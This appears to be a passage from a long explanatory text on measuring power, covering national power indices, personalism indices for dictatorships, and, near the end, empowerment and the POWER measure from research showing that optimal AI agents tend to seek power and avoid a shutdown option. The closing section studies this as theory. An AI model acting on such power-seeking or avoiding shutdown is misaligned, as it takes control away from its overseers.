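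The Asia Power Index combines 131 indicators into eight measures. Four cover resources and make up 55% of the score: economic capability and military capability (17.5% each), and resilience and future resources (10% each). The other four cover influence and make up the remaining 45%: economic relationships (15%), and defence networks, diplomatic influence and cultural influence (10% each). The defence networks measure includes alliances, which CINC doesn't count. The United States has defence treaties with Japan, South Korea, Australia, the Philippines and Thailand, whereas China's only formal ally is North Korea.

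Including influence brings the index closer to what most people mean by power, but it also mixes the sources of power with its results. A strong navy raises a country's score for military capability, and may raise its overall score a second time by attracting allies.

The choice of weights can also change the ranking, as it did for the two senators compared on taxes and foreign policy. Suppose country X scores 90 for resources and 60 for influence, and country Y scores 75 and 80. If resources count for 55% of the total and influence for 45%, Y leads by 77.3 to 76.5. If the weights are 65% and 35%, X leads by 79.5 to 76.8.

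The choice of region matters most for a country like Russia. Russia's CINC score is about five times Australia's, but the two are almost level in the Asia Power Index, because that index measures power in the Indo-Pacific, and many of Russia's forces and much of its diplomacy are in Europe. An index of power in eastern Europe would presumably put Australia near the bottom.

The Lowy Institute also sorts countries into classes, which can make small changes look large. India's score rose from 39.1 in 2024 to 40.0 in 2025, just enough to move it from "middle power" to "major power". Japan, with 38.8, remained a middle power.

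### Subtracting the costs of a large population

Both indices mostly add up what a country has. Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* that gross totals such as population and gross domestic product (GDP) mislead because they leave out a country's liabilities. A billion people produce a great deal but also consume most of it. Their government has to feed, police and defend them before it can spend anything on influencing other countries. One country may therefore have far more left over than another with the same GDP.

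Ideally an analyst would subtract these costs from a country's resources, but few countries have good figures for them, especially for earlier centuries. Beckley's substitute is to multiply GDP by GDP per head, on the reasoning that a country with a high income per head usually has more to spare. Since GDP per head is GDP divided by population, the index is equal to:

GDP² / population

If two countries have the same GDP and one has twice as many people, the more populous one gets half the other's score. If two identical countries merge, their union scores twice as much as either did alone, so the score still rises with size.

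China and Britain in 1870 show how much the correction can matter. The figures below are rounded estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, in 1990 dollars. The last row uses another net measure, surplus domestic product, which *The Balance of Power and War* describes as GDP minus the spending needed to keep the population alive. The calculation here assumes that bare subsistence costs $400 a head.

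| | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 358 million | 31 million |
| GDP | $190 billion | $100 billion |
| GDP per head | $530 | $3,190 |
| GDP × GDP per head, with China set at 1 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Surplus over subsistence | $47 billion | $88 billion |

China's economy was nearly twice as large as Britain's, but Britain scores more than three times as high on Beckley's index and almost twice as high on the surplus. These net measures fit the history of the period better than economic size does. Britain defeated China in the Opium Wars of 1839–42 and 1856–60, the second time with France, and forced it to open ports to foreign trade. For much of this period the Chinese government was also fighting the Taiping rebels, in a civil war that killed perhaps twenty million people.

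The timing fits less well. By Maddison's estimates, China's score on Beckley's index was more than twice Britain's in 1820, and the two scores were about equal in 1850. Britain therefore seems to have won the first Opium War before it overtook China on the index. Its steam-powered gunboats probably contributed more to that victory than its income per head did.

Multiplying GDP by income per head is also a crude way to subtract costs. Suppose a country of 10 million people with a GDP of $100 billion acquires a province of 30 million people who produce $30 billion. Its score on Beckley's index falls from 100²/10 = 1,000 to 130²/40 = 423. But the province produces $1,000 a head, well above subsistence, so the country's surplus rises from $96 billion to $114 billion. The province might be so hard to govern that it makes the country weaker, but the index would fall just as much if the province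 were easy to govern.

Comparisons of states today depend heavily on which prices are used to measure GDP. In 2024 the United States had a GDP of about $29 trillion and 340 million people. China had 1.41 billion people and a GDP of about $19 trillion at market exchange rates, which puts the United States ahead by almost ten to one on Beckley's index. Economists often adjust for China's lower prices, which raises its GDP to about $38 trillion and shrinks the American lead to about 2.4 to one. Market rates are the better guide when a government buys oil or foreign equipment, and adjusted prices are better when it pays its own soldiers.

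### Do the indices predict who wins?

Beckley tested his index on wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years. An index predicts a contest correctly if the side with the higher score wins, and Beckley's did so more often than the gross measures. He also replaced the gross measures used in recent studies with his own index, and most of the statistical models then fitted the data better.

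That is good evidence that net resources are the better rough guide, at least for great powers. The improvement in fit is weaker evidence than the success rates, because the researchers measured it on the same data they used to estimate their models.

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested CINC more strictly. Researchers often turn two countries' CINC scores into a *capability ratio*, which is one country's score divided by the sum of both. Against the United States in 2007, China's ratio was 0.199/(0.199 + 0.142) = 0.58. They found that the ratio was barely better than random guessing at predicting how militarised disputes ended. These disputes range from threats of force to full wars, and most end without a winner, so forecasting them requires estimating how likely a stalemate is as well as which side is stronger.

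The formula was the main problem, since Carroll and Kenkel got much better predictions from the same six resources. They used machine learning to combine many statistical models and find which patterns in the data went with victory, defeat or stalemate. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score improved on random guessing about ten times as much as the capability ratio did.

A DOE score gives the chance that each of two countries would win a conflict between them. Scoring pairs can capture patterns that a single ranking cannot. For example, A might be likely to beat B, and B to beat C, while C is likely to beat A because its mix of resources suits it to that opponent. But a DOE score is harder to interpret than a CINC score, because it depends on many models. It is easy to see why China's steel production raises its CINC score, but harder to trace the reasons for a DOE score.

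The score is also narrower than Dahl's measure of power because it estimates only the chance of winning a dispute, not the chance that the other side would have given way without one.

Carroll and Kenkel then replaced the standard measure with DOE scores in 18 earlier studies. The models usually fit better, including on data not used to estimate them. Using DOE scores also changed the conclusion of another study, by Reed and colleagues. Conflict was now always most likely when the country that gained least from existing arrangements had most of the power.

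According to *The Balance of Power and War*, measures of state power correlate so strongly that choosing one over another is unlikely to make a massive difference to most research. But much of that correlation comes from pairs like the United States and Belize, where almost any measure will put the first far above the second. Measures are more likely to disagree about countries that are fairly close in power, which is also where a researcher most needs a good one.

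Tests of a power measure against the outcomes of disputes leave out the cases where a weaker country gives in without a dispute. If a country with ten times its neighbour's resources demands fishing rights and gets them at once, there is no dispute to record. A measure could therefore be bad at predicting the outcomes of disputes and still be a fair guide to which countries usually get their way.

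There is some evidence that the cases are selected like this. *The Balance of Power and War* compares CINC scores with the record of military confrontations from 1816 to 2014. It finds that a country was more likely to start a confrontation the stronger it was relative to the other country in the pair, yet very unequal pairs were less likely to have a confrontation than equal ones. To see how both can be true, suppose two equal countries each have a 1.2% chance of starting a confrontation in a given year, for a total risk of about 2.4%. If the chance in an unequal pair is 1.4% for the stronger country and 0.4% for the weaker, the total is only about 1.8%. Both effects were tiny, so the balance of resources is little help in predicting whether two countries will fight.

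### Resources for what?

The political scientist David Baldwin has a more basic objection to all these indices. In *Power and International Relations*, he says it makes no sense to talk about a state's capabilities in general, without at least implying who is trying to get whom to do what. A good poker hand may be a bad bridge hand. Likewise, someone estimating Guatemala's power has to know whether it is in a border dispute with El Salvador or negotiating a trade agreement with the United States.

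Baldwin argues that a resource can be useful for one purpose and harmful for another. His examples include bombers loaded with nuclear weapons when a crisis requires conventional ones and there is no time to reload. A stock of arms that deters one country may also start an arms race with another.

A state's power also depends on the people it is trying to influence. A state has its territory and population whatever others think of them, but money and weapons are *power* resources only if they can change somebody's behaviour, which depends on what the other side wants and fears. Baldwin gives the example of masochists, against whom threats don't work very well.

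An overall score for a state's power is doubtful even if the data are perfect, because a state's influence can vary from one issue to another. Japan may have more influence over economic matters than military ones, and North Korea the reverse. Shoppers can compare a car with a haircut because both have prices, but there is no common measure for comparing a trade concession with a military withdrawal.

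The usual reply is that some resources transfer between uses well enough to rank states roughly. Money can pay for soldiers, foreign aid, diplomats or research, and a rich country that lacks a navy can build one. Baldwin accepts that money, time and information are useful in more situations than most resources. GDP or Beckley's index seems a sensible place to start when judging which of two countries is likely to have more influence over the next thirty years, on matters nobody can list in advance. Both are much worse guides to a crisis next month, since a navy takes many years to build.

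The political scientists Robert Art and Kenneth Waltz argue that power transfers more easily between uses when a state has more of it. Baldwin replies that this confuses how much a state has with how versatile each resource is. A rich person can buy more things than a poor person, but the rich person's dollar is no more versatile. His reply is persuasive about what versatility means, but it doesn't change how states rank in power, because the richer state can still do more things.

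Baldwin argues that a statement about power can name a matter and a target and still be as broad as the analyst likes. He is answering critics who worry that this requirement would make it impossible to generalise. The DOE score, for example, covers any pair of states over two centuries, but only for one matter, the outcome of a militarised dispute. Once Carroll and Kenkel had specified that outcome, they could use the record of past disputes to work out how much each resource counted.

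The Vietnam War shows how far a general ranking can mislead. The United States had about ten times North Vietnam's population and a vastly larger economy, so it was far ahead on both gross and net measures. By 1969 it had more than 500,000 troops in Vietnam, and during the war it dropped more than twice as many tons of bombs on Indochina as it had in the Second World War. It wanted the North to stop fighting for control of the South, but the last American combat troops left in 1973 and the North captured Saigon in 1975.

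Counting resources by country also understates what the North could draw on, since the Soviet Union and China supplied it with weapons and other aid. But adding the entire Soviet and Chinese economies to the North's total would be just as misleading, because the two countries committed only a small part of their resources.

A defender of the indices could say that the United States had the power to win and chose not to use all of it. As discussed earlier, an actor's reluctance to use a resource doesn't always reduce its power. That reply works for some aims, such as destroying Hanoi, which the United States could have done with nuclear weapons. But getting North Vietnam's government to abandon the war was a different aim, and its leaders kept fighting even though they probably lost more than a million soldiers, against about 58,000 American dead. The nuclear weapons that could not end the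 war may still have been deterring a Soviet attack on Western Europe at the same time.

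## How far a dictator controls his own regime

Indices of national power treat each state as a single actor, so they don't show who makes its decisions. Even in a dictatorship, that person may not be the dictator. In December 1981 the commanders of Argentina's armed forces removed the president, General Roberto Viola, after less than nine months in office. Mexico's presidents dominated the country's politics for most of the twentieth century, but they governed through the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) and had to step down after one six-year term. Idi Amin, who ruled Uganda from 1971 to 1979, had no party or junta to answer to.

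Political scientists call rule like Amin's *personalist*, because power belongs to the ruler and not to a party or an army. In 1999 Barbara Geddes proposed sorting dictatorships into personalist, military and single-party regimes. Such labels usually apply to a regime for its whole life, so they miss changes in the ruler's power. The Soviet Union was a one-party state for almost its whole history, including under Stalin, who could have his colleagues shot, and Nikita Khrushchev, whose colleagues voted him out.

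In *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, Wright treats party dominance, military rule and personalism as three separate scales, and a regime can move along each from year to year. A regime's scores on these scales are largely unrelated to the usual measures of democracy. A ruler can therefore gain a great deal of power over his own officials while the country's democracy score stays the same.

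### Eight questions about a ruler

Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz built the best-known personalism index for their 2018 book *How Dictatorships Work*. For every dictatorship and every year from 1946 to 2010, coders answered eight questions about the ruler:

- Does he personally control the security services?
- Does he choose the members of the ruling party's executive committee?
- Is that committee a rubber stamp, or missing altogether?
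- Did he create the party himself?
- Does high office depend on loyalty to him?
- Does he promote officers because they are loyal to him?
- Has he set up an armed force of his own, such as a presidential guard?
- Does he jail or kill officers without a fair trial?

The index measures power-over, and its domain is the small group of people who help the ruler govern. It doesn't cover his power over ordinary citizens or other countries.

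For Stalin in 1950, when several generals were shot after secret trials, six of the answers are fairly clearly yes. He had not founded the Communist Party, and he didn't need a private army. Khrushchev at the start of 1964 is harder to score. He had promoted most of the men on the party's ruling committee, which suggests that he controlled appointments to it. In October those men removed him, with the help of the head of the KGB. A diplomat writing in January might have answered yes to the questions about the committee and the security services, while a historian who knows about October might answer no to both. Coders mostly work from histories, so a ruler's later fate may influence his score for earlier years.

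### From eight answers to one score

Adding up the yeses would treat every answer as equally informative. Geddes, Wright and Frantz instead treated personalism as a *latent variable*, meaning a quantity that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from things they can. Examiners use the same method, known as item response theory, to estimate a student's ability from a set of test answers. The chance of a yes to question k is

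P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αₖθ − βₖ)))

where θ is the ruler's level of personalism. The difficulty, βₖ, is higher for questions that seldom get a yes. The discrimination, αₖ, is higher for questions that separate strong rulers from weak ones more sharply.

Suppose there are only two questions, and a ruler's θ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 before anyone answers them. The first question has α = 1 and β = 0, and the second has α = 2 and β = 2 (all invented). The chances of a yes are as follows.

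| Ruler's θ | Controls the security services | Kills officers without a fair trial |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The chance that a ruler controls the security services but doesn't kill officers is 0.27 × 0.98 = 0.26 if θ is −1, 0.44 if it is 0 and 0.37 if it is 1. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 0.25, 0.41 and 0.34 for the three values of θ, so this ruler's expected θ is 0.09. A ruler who kills officers but doesn't control the security services gets 0.59, because the question about killing officers has twice the discrimination and a yes to it counts for more. A ruler who does both gets 0.84, and one who does neither gets −0.45.

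In practice the α and β values are also unknown, and the computer estimates them along with every ruler's θ. It gives a high α to questions whose answers tend to agree with the answers to the other questions. Geddes, Wright and Frantz then rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.6 means that the pattern of answers puts a ruler above one with 0.5. It doesn't mean that the ruler controls 60% of decisions, and it is not a difference in probabilities like Dahl's M.

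### Two indices that disagree about the same rulers

The elites who install a dictator can usually remove him too. In *Measuring the Consolidation of Power in Nondemocracies*, Gandhi and Sumner (2020) treat a ruler as consolidating power as he escapes this threat. Like the personalism index, their measure is a latent variable, and both use purges of officers and whether the ruler created his own party. Gandhi and Sumner also include purges of civilians, changes in the cabinet, which offices the ruler holds, and whether members of his family are in power, but not who controls the secret police.

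Because of these choices, the two indices can rate the same leaders differently. *Can't coalesce, can't constrain* (Kaire 2022) puts both on a common scale, reversed so that a high score means a strong elite. In Mexico, the personalism index barely changes for decades, while Gandhi and Sumner's index puts the party elite at its strongest under Miguel de la Madrid and Carlos Salinas, who governed from 1982 to 1994. That is odd, because historians regard both as dominant presidents, and later presidents in this period sidelined the oil workers and other unions that the party had once depended on.

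Gandhi and Sumner's scores show a weak army and party in Robert Mugabe's Zimbabwe, while the personalism index shows stronger ones. Kaire thinks the personalism index is right, since Mugabe kept making concessions to officers and party officials for their support until they were strong enough to oust him, which they did in 2017. But the comparison ends in 2008, and a weak army and party could have become strong by 2017.

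A cruder measure, by Beatriz Magaloni and colleagues, uses only time in office. As Márquez describes it in *An index of personal power*, it takes each leader's share of the years since the regime began, squares the shares and adds them up. Counting whole years, it gives these scores for the Soviet Union.

| Leader and year | Years served by each leader so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lenin, 1920 | 3 | 1.00 |
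| Stalin, 1930 | 6, 6 | 0.50 |
| Stalin, 1937 | 6, 13 | 0.57 |
| Stalin, 1953 | 6, 29 | 0.72 |
| Khrushchev, 1964 | 6, 29, 11 | 0.47 |
| Brezhnev, 1982 | 6, 29, 11, 18 | 0.32 |

Stalin at the height of the Great Terror scores far below Lenin in 1920, simply because Lenin was the regime's first leader.

The tenure score shows the same weakness for China. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues introduced term limits, a retirement age and regular meetings of party bodies to prevent what they called the overconcentration of power. *China in Xi's "New Era"*, an article from April 2018, describes Xi Jinping's rule as a return to personalistic government, and China abolished the presidential term limit that spring. Yet if Deng counts as leader from 1980 to 1997, the tenure score falls from 0.29 when Xi took over in 2012 to 0.23 in 2026, because Mao's 27 years are a shrinking share of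 the total. Márquez included the score in a broader latent index anyway, relying on the model to give it less weight if it did not match the other indicators.

### Parliaments and courts

The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project measures two other limits on a ruler. Its index of legislative constraints measures how well the legislature, prosecutors and other agencies can question and investigate the executive. Its index of judicial constraints covers whether the executive obeys the constitution and the courts, and how independent the courts are. V-Dem also rates democracies, so its indices can show power concentrating before a country becomes a dictatorship. Márquez shows that in Russia, both constraints grew stronger as the Soviet Union broke up, then began to weaken when Vladimir Putin came to office.

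These constraints differ from the ones Khrushchev faced. The Soviet parliament and courts never restrained him, so he would look almost unconstrained on V-Dem's indices, even in the month his colleagues dismissed him. The personalism index is a better guide than V-Dem's figures to whether a ruler's own side can stop him, though V-Dem's are better for judging whether he has to obey the law.

Around five experts independently rate each country and year on each of V-Dem's questions. An average of their ratings would be misleading if some experts were stricter than others. Suppose a strict expert gives country X a 1 for the independence of its courts, and a lenient one gives country Y a 2. Both also read a description of the same imaginary country, which the strict expert rates 1 and the lenient one 2. Their ratings of the imaginary country differ by just as much as their ratings of X and Y,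 so X and Y probably have equally independent courts. V-Dem's statistical model makes this kind of correction, gives less weight to experts whose ratings are erratic, and reports a margin of uncertainty. Imaginary countries are useful because few experts rate more than one real country.

### Have the experts become more pessimistic?

The model can correct for one strict expert, but a change in how strictly all the experts grade is much harder to detect. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that such a change might explain part of the worldwide decline in democracy that V-Dem reports. They looked at facts that need little judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline. They suggested that news coverage of democratic collapse might have led experts to grade recent years more harshly than earlier ones.

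V-Dem's researchers replied that countable facts leave out much of what has changed. A government that takes over the courts and the broadcasters may still hold elections on time and occasionally lose one. This reply is persuasive for measures of concentrated power, since a ruler can stop a court from ruling against him without closing it. The researchers also searched their data for signs that experts had become harsher and found little. Whether the experts have changed is harder to settle. The best test would be to have the same experts rate the same imaginary countries every few years, because a drop in those ratings could only come from the experts.

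Automatic coding avoids relying on expert opinion but has other problems. *Personalism in Dictatorships*, an online dataset, scores 497 autocrats on 11 indicators, which a program extracts from constitutions, Wikipedia and the database Wikidata. Seven of the indicators concern the ruler's personality cult, including statues and banknotes. If Wikidata lists no relatives in government, the program codes the ruler as having none, so a poorly documented ruler can look less personalist than he was. Each leader also gets a single score for his whole time in power, so the dataset can't be used to track how a leader consolidated power.

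### Mapping who influences whom

These measures all describe the ruler, but Brams (1968), in *Measuring the Concentration of Power in Political Systems*, mapped the relations among everyone who takes part in decisions. An arrow from A to B means that A influences B. People who can all influence one another, directly or through others, form a *mutual influence set*. A *minority control set* is one person or a small group that influences others but is not influenced by them.

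In the simplest cases, the concentration index is the share of decision-makers outside the controlling group. Suppose a dictator influences a general, a police chief, a party secretary and a finance minister, and none of them influences him. He alone is the controlling group, so the index is 4/5. If the general can influence the dictator too, the two form the controlling group, and the index drops to 3/5. If all four can influence him, nobody is outside the group and the index is zero.

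Brams adjusted the index for people the controlling group can't influence. In one example, two of 13 decision-makers are in control, so the index is 11/13 = 0.85. One of the other 11 is beyond their influence, and leaving him out of both counts lowers the index to 10/12 = 0.83.

An arrow shows that one person influences another but not how strongly, so a general who can veto a war counts the same as one who can occasionally change the dictator's mind. The index also doesn't distinguish direct from indirect influence, so a ruler who commands two officials scores the same as one who commands only the first and influences the second through him. Brams noticed this and suggested giving extra weight to direct links.

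Deciding where to draw the arrows is harder still. Brams tried the method on eight communist countries, using official visits as evidence of influence. For the later of his two periods, he counted two countries as linked if they had met at least five times, which gave nine links among the 28 pairs. A minimum of six meetings would have left only five links, and at least two countries would have had none. Visits are also weak evidence of who influences whom, since a leader may travel to give orders or to receive them.

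### What the scores predict

The clearest effect size is for economic growth. In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) used Gandhi and Sumner's measure to divide autocracies into personalist and institutionalised ones. Between 1961 and 2010, incomes grew by an average of 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37% in personalist ones. At those rates, incomes over fifty years would multiply by 3.1 in institutionalised autocracies and nearly double in personalist ones.

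These are simple averages, and countries with personalist rulers may differ in other ways. Blattman and colleagues therefore compared each country with itself before and after a change of regime, allowing for worldwide trends and for the recessions that often come before such changes. They repeated this with six measures of personalism and eight definitions of autocracy. Under some definitions, there was no growth penalty for autocracy, but whenever one appeared, it came from the personalist regimes. This is fairly strong evidence, because a quirk of one index is unlikely to produce the same result in all six. But the comparison can't rule out that something else, such as a threat of civil war, both slows growth and helps a ruler concentrate power.

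Personalist rule is also associated with more repression. Kaire compared three indices on data from 1949 to 2008 and found that human rights were worse where the elite was weaker, whichever index he used. His own index fitted the data best and still detected the relationship in a random 40% of the sample, when the other two no longer did. These tests show how clearly an index detects the relationship, not how much repression would fall if the elite grew stronger. For the other two indices, the relationship is also partly circular, because they count purges of officers as a sign of personalism, and killing officers is itself repression. Kaire's index does not include purges.

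The political scientist Jessica Weeks found in 2012 that dictators whom no domestic group could punish started more conflicts than those who had to answer to a party. One likely reason is that such a ruler suffers less when a war goes badly.

In her 1999 study, Geddes found that military regimes lasted about nine years on average, personalist regimes about 15 and single-party regimes about 23. A dictator who escapes his officers' control may therefore last longer than a junta, but a party that can replace its leaders usually outlasts him.

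A dictator with more control over his regime can have less power to achieve anything with it. Personalist rulers may prefer loyal subordinates to competent ones, and officials who fear execution may hide bad news from them, such as a failed harvest.

### Why a dictator needs his officers

A dictator may have the formal power to appoint and dismiss everybody, but he needs other people to carry out the dismissals. In June 1957 a majority of the Soviet party's ruling committee tried to remove Khrushchev. He survived because Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defence minister, used military aircraft to bring members of the larger Central Committee to Moscow, where they overruled the plotters. Four months later Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov, presumably because Zhukov could also have overthrown him.

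Officers can only use this power if they act together. In an invented example, a coup needs six of a country's eight commanders, and each is equally likely to join or stay loyal. If each decides alone, the chance that at least six join is 37 in 256, or about 14%. If they trust one another and decide as a group, the chance is 50%, although none has become more hostile to the ruler. This gives dictators a reason to split their armies into rival forces.

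Kaire builds this into his index with a short formula:

elite collective action = power-sharing + cohesion × power-sharing

Power-sharing measures how much the elite controls, such as a strong party or an independent legislature, and cohesion measures how united it is. Both run from 0 to 1. The elite's threat to the dictator is scored as power-sharing multiplied by one plus cohesion. An elite with power-sharing of 0.8 and cohesion of 0.2 scores 0.96, while one with 0.5 and 1.0 scores 1.0, so the second is the greater threat even though it controls less. North Korea's elite is united but has very little power of its own. If its power-sharing were 0.1 and its cohesion 0.9, it would score only 0.19.

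The formula also explains the case of Mexico, where reforms that began in 1977 let opposition parties into Congress. De la Madrid recalled in his memoirs that his power as president kept growing even with the opposition in Congress, because the old guard of the PRI realised that he could now find allies elsewhere.

Purges are harder to interpret. In October 2025 the Chinese Communist Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. Xi may have acted because the generals were too weak to resist, or because he was afraid of them. In either case, such a purge would count towards a higher score on the personalism index.

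Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu would have scored high on almost any of these indices. He controlled the party and the secret police, and his wife was deputy prime minister. On 22 December 1989, after days of protests in which soldiers had fired on crowds, the army changed sides. He fled the capital that day, and soldiers executed him three days later. His power had depended on people who could refuse his orders. That limit would weaken if rulers could replace soldiers and officials with AI.

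## The futures an agent in a maze can reach

Researchers who study artificial agents can calculate an agent's power-to exactly in a computer simulation, because the programmer decides what can happen there. Nobody could have done the same for Ceaușescu in November 1989, because nobody could have listed everything his soldiers might do the next month.

A simulated agent moves among *states*, such as the cells of a maze. In each state it chooses an *action*, such as a step north, and *transition probabilities* give the chance that an action leads to each possible next state. On a slippery floor, a step north might succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise leave the agent where it was. Mathematicians call this kind of model a Markov decision process.

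### Counting destinations in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure called *empowerment* in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). They treated the agent's actions as messages sent and the states it later perceives as messages received. The more someone could learn about the actions from the resulting states, the more control the agent has.

The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If A is the agent's action, or a series of actions, and S is the state it perceives afterwards, the uncertainty about S is its *entropy*:

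H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Knowing the action usually reduces this uncertainty, and the average reduction is the *mutual information* between A and S. Empowerment is the largest reduction the agent could produce by varying how often it takes each action:

empowerment = max over p(a) of [H(S) − H(S | A)]

Suppose four actions lead with certainty to four different rooms. If the agent takes each action a quarter of the time, H(S) is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The action determines the room, so H(S | A) is zero and empowerment is 2 bits. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach.

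Redundant actions don't change the result, because the formula takes the maximum over all the ways an agent could choose its actions. If two of three doors open into the same room, an agent that picks each door with equal probability gets 0.92 bits. If it picks the third door half the time, it gets 1 bit, which is the correct value for two rooms.

Unreliable actions count for less. Suppose one button sends a lift up and another sends it down, but faulty wiring swaps the results 11% of the time. If the agent presses each button half the time, H(S) is 1 bit. The uncertainty that remains when the button is known is

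−0.11 log₂ 0.11 − 0.89 log₂ 0.89 = 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50

so empowerment is half a bit. The table compares it with Dahl's M, taking "the lift goes up" as the response and the "up" button as the means.

| Chance of a swap | Dahl's M | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11% | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 89% | −0.78 | 0.50 |

Empowerment falls much faster than M as the lift becomes less reliable. In the last row, M is negative because the buttons nearly always do the opposite of what they are labelled to do. Empowerment is back to half a bit, because an agent that understood the wiring could press the other button.

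### The original maze

Klyubin and colleagues tried the measure in a maze of 10 by 10 cells with walls between some of them. At each step the agent could move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it was, and it could sense only its position. Every move had a predictable result, so the number of bits depends only on how many cells the agent could reach.

| Steps | Most enclosed cell | Most open cell |
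|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 bits (2 cells) | 2.32 bits (5 cells) |
| 2 | 1.58 bits (3 cells) | 3.70 bits (13 cells) |
| 5 | 3.46 bits (11 cells) | 5.52 bits (46 cells) |
| 10 | 4.50 bits (about 23 cells) | 6.41 bits (85 cells) |

An agent in a dead end can only step back or stay put, so its empowerment over one step is 1 bit. Cells with high empowerment over ten steps tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, so looking only a few moves ahead gave a fair indication of how central a cell was.

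The result depends on how many steps the analyst allows. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment* that over one step, an agent in a small locked room can score as high as one in an open field. Over 100 steps, an agent could get from any of the maze's 100 cells to any other, so every cell would score log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do everything from everywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another.

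Empowerment also depends on what the agent can perceive. In another experiment, Klyubin and colleagues put a box on an open grid, where an agent can normally reach 61 cells in five steps, giving it an empowerment of 5.93 bits. A box that the agent couldn't move blocked its way and lowered empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that it could push and see raised empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could control the box's final position as well as its own. If the agent could push the box but not see it, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, as if the box were not there.

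The measure deliberately leaves out effects that the agent can't perceive. *Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gives the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron fire. If you never perceive the effect, it doesn't count as your control. That makes sense for an agent deciding where to go next, but it's a bad rule for judging power over others. A factory's owners can do great harm to the people downstream by poisoning a river without noticing.

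An analyst can avoid this problem by choosing which results to count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this with a "sensor" that picks out the parts of the future state the agent tries to control. A sensor that recorded the river's condition would bring the factory's effects into the calculation.

Empowerment can have a marginal return too. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) calculate the most empowerment an agent can get on a given energy budget, and recommend reporting how much each additional joule adds. Suppose that at each step a robot can either stay put, which uses no energy, or move to another room, which uses one joule. On an average budget of 0.1 joules per step, it can move one time in ten, which gives it 0.47 bits of empowerment. Doubling the budget raises this to 0.72 bits. Increasing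 the budget beyond 0.5 joules adds nothing, because the robot already has one bit, the maximum for two options.

### The best reward an agent can expect

Empowerment treats all destinations as equally worth reaching. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) instead defines POWER, a measure of how well an agent could do at a range of possible goals.

Each goal is a reward function R, which gives every state a number. An agent that values the future slightly less than the present multiplies rewards by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step it has to wait. V\*(s) is the largest discounted total it could collect from state s if it always acted in the best way for that goal. POWER averages this over a distribution of goals:

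POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and has no control over that reward. The fraction in front turns the discounted total into a reward per step. If the agent can get a reward of r at every later step, the total is rγ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives r.

Suppose the agent can move in one step to any of k end states, where it then stays. Each end state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and the agent goes to the one with the highest reward. The chance that all k rewards are below x is xᵏ, so the expected highest reward is the integral of 1 − xᵏ from 0 to 1, which is k/(k + 1).

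| End states within reach | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 0.99 |

Each additional option adds less to both empowerment and POWER than the one before. But doubling the number of options always adds one bit of empowerment, while POWER cannot exceed 1. An agent with ten options is already very likely to have a good one, so ninety more raise its POWER by only 0.08.

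Turner and colleagues think POWER handles choices along the way better than empowerment does. Suppose a traveller chooses one of two inns and then one of two cities. In one country, each inn has a road to only one city, a different one for each inn, while in another, both inns have roads to both cities. In both countries, the traveller can reach two inns after one step and two cities after two, so empowerment is 1 bit for either number of steps. But only in the second country can the traveller always combine the better inn with the better city. If the inn and the city count equally and all four rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the highest average reward the traveller can get has an expected value of 0.67 in the second country and 0.62 in the first.

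POWER also has the problem of the Greek gods. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an agent can move between two states in a single step in either direction, the POWER of those states differs by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. A very patient agent, with γ close to 1, would therefore have almost the same POWER everywhere in a connected maze. Raising the discount factor has much the same effect as increasing the number of steps in empowerment.

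### What the theorem proves

Turner and colleagues wanted to test the *instrumental convergence* thesis, an old claim about artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Critics replied that people who accept this thesis are attributing human ambitions to machines.

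Suppose an agent at a fork can go left, where it will be shut down, or right, where it can choose between two rooms and stay in the one it picks. The three end states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Going right is best in four of the six possible orders, because in those four the reward of 3 is in one of the rooms.

The theorem generalises this count to any reward function and every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. If the long-run outcomes available on the right include a copy of those on the left, at least as many shuffles make right strictly better as make left strictly better. The proof pairs each shuffle that makes left better with one that makes right better, obtained by swapping the rewards of the states on the left with those of their copies on the right.

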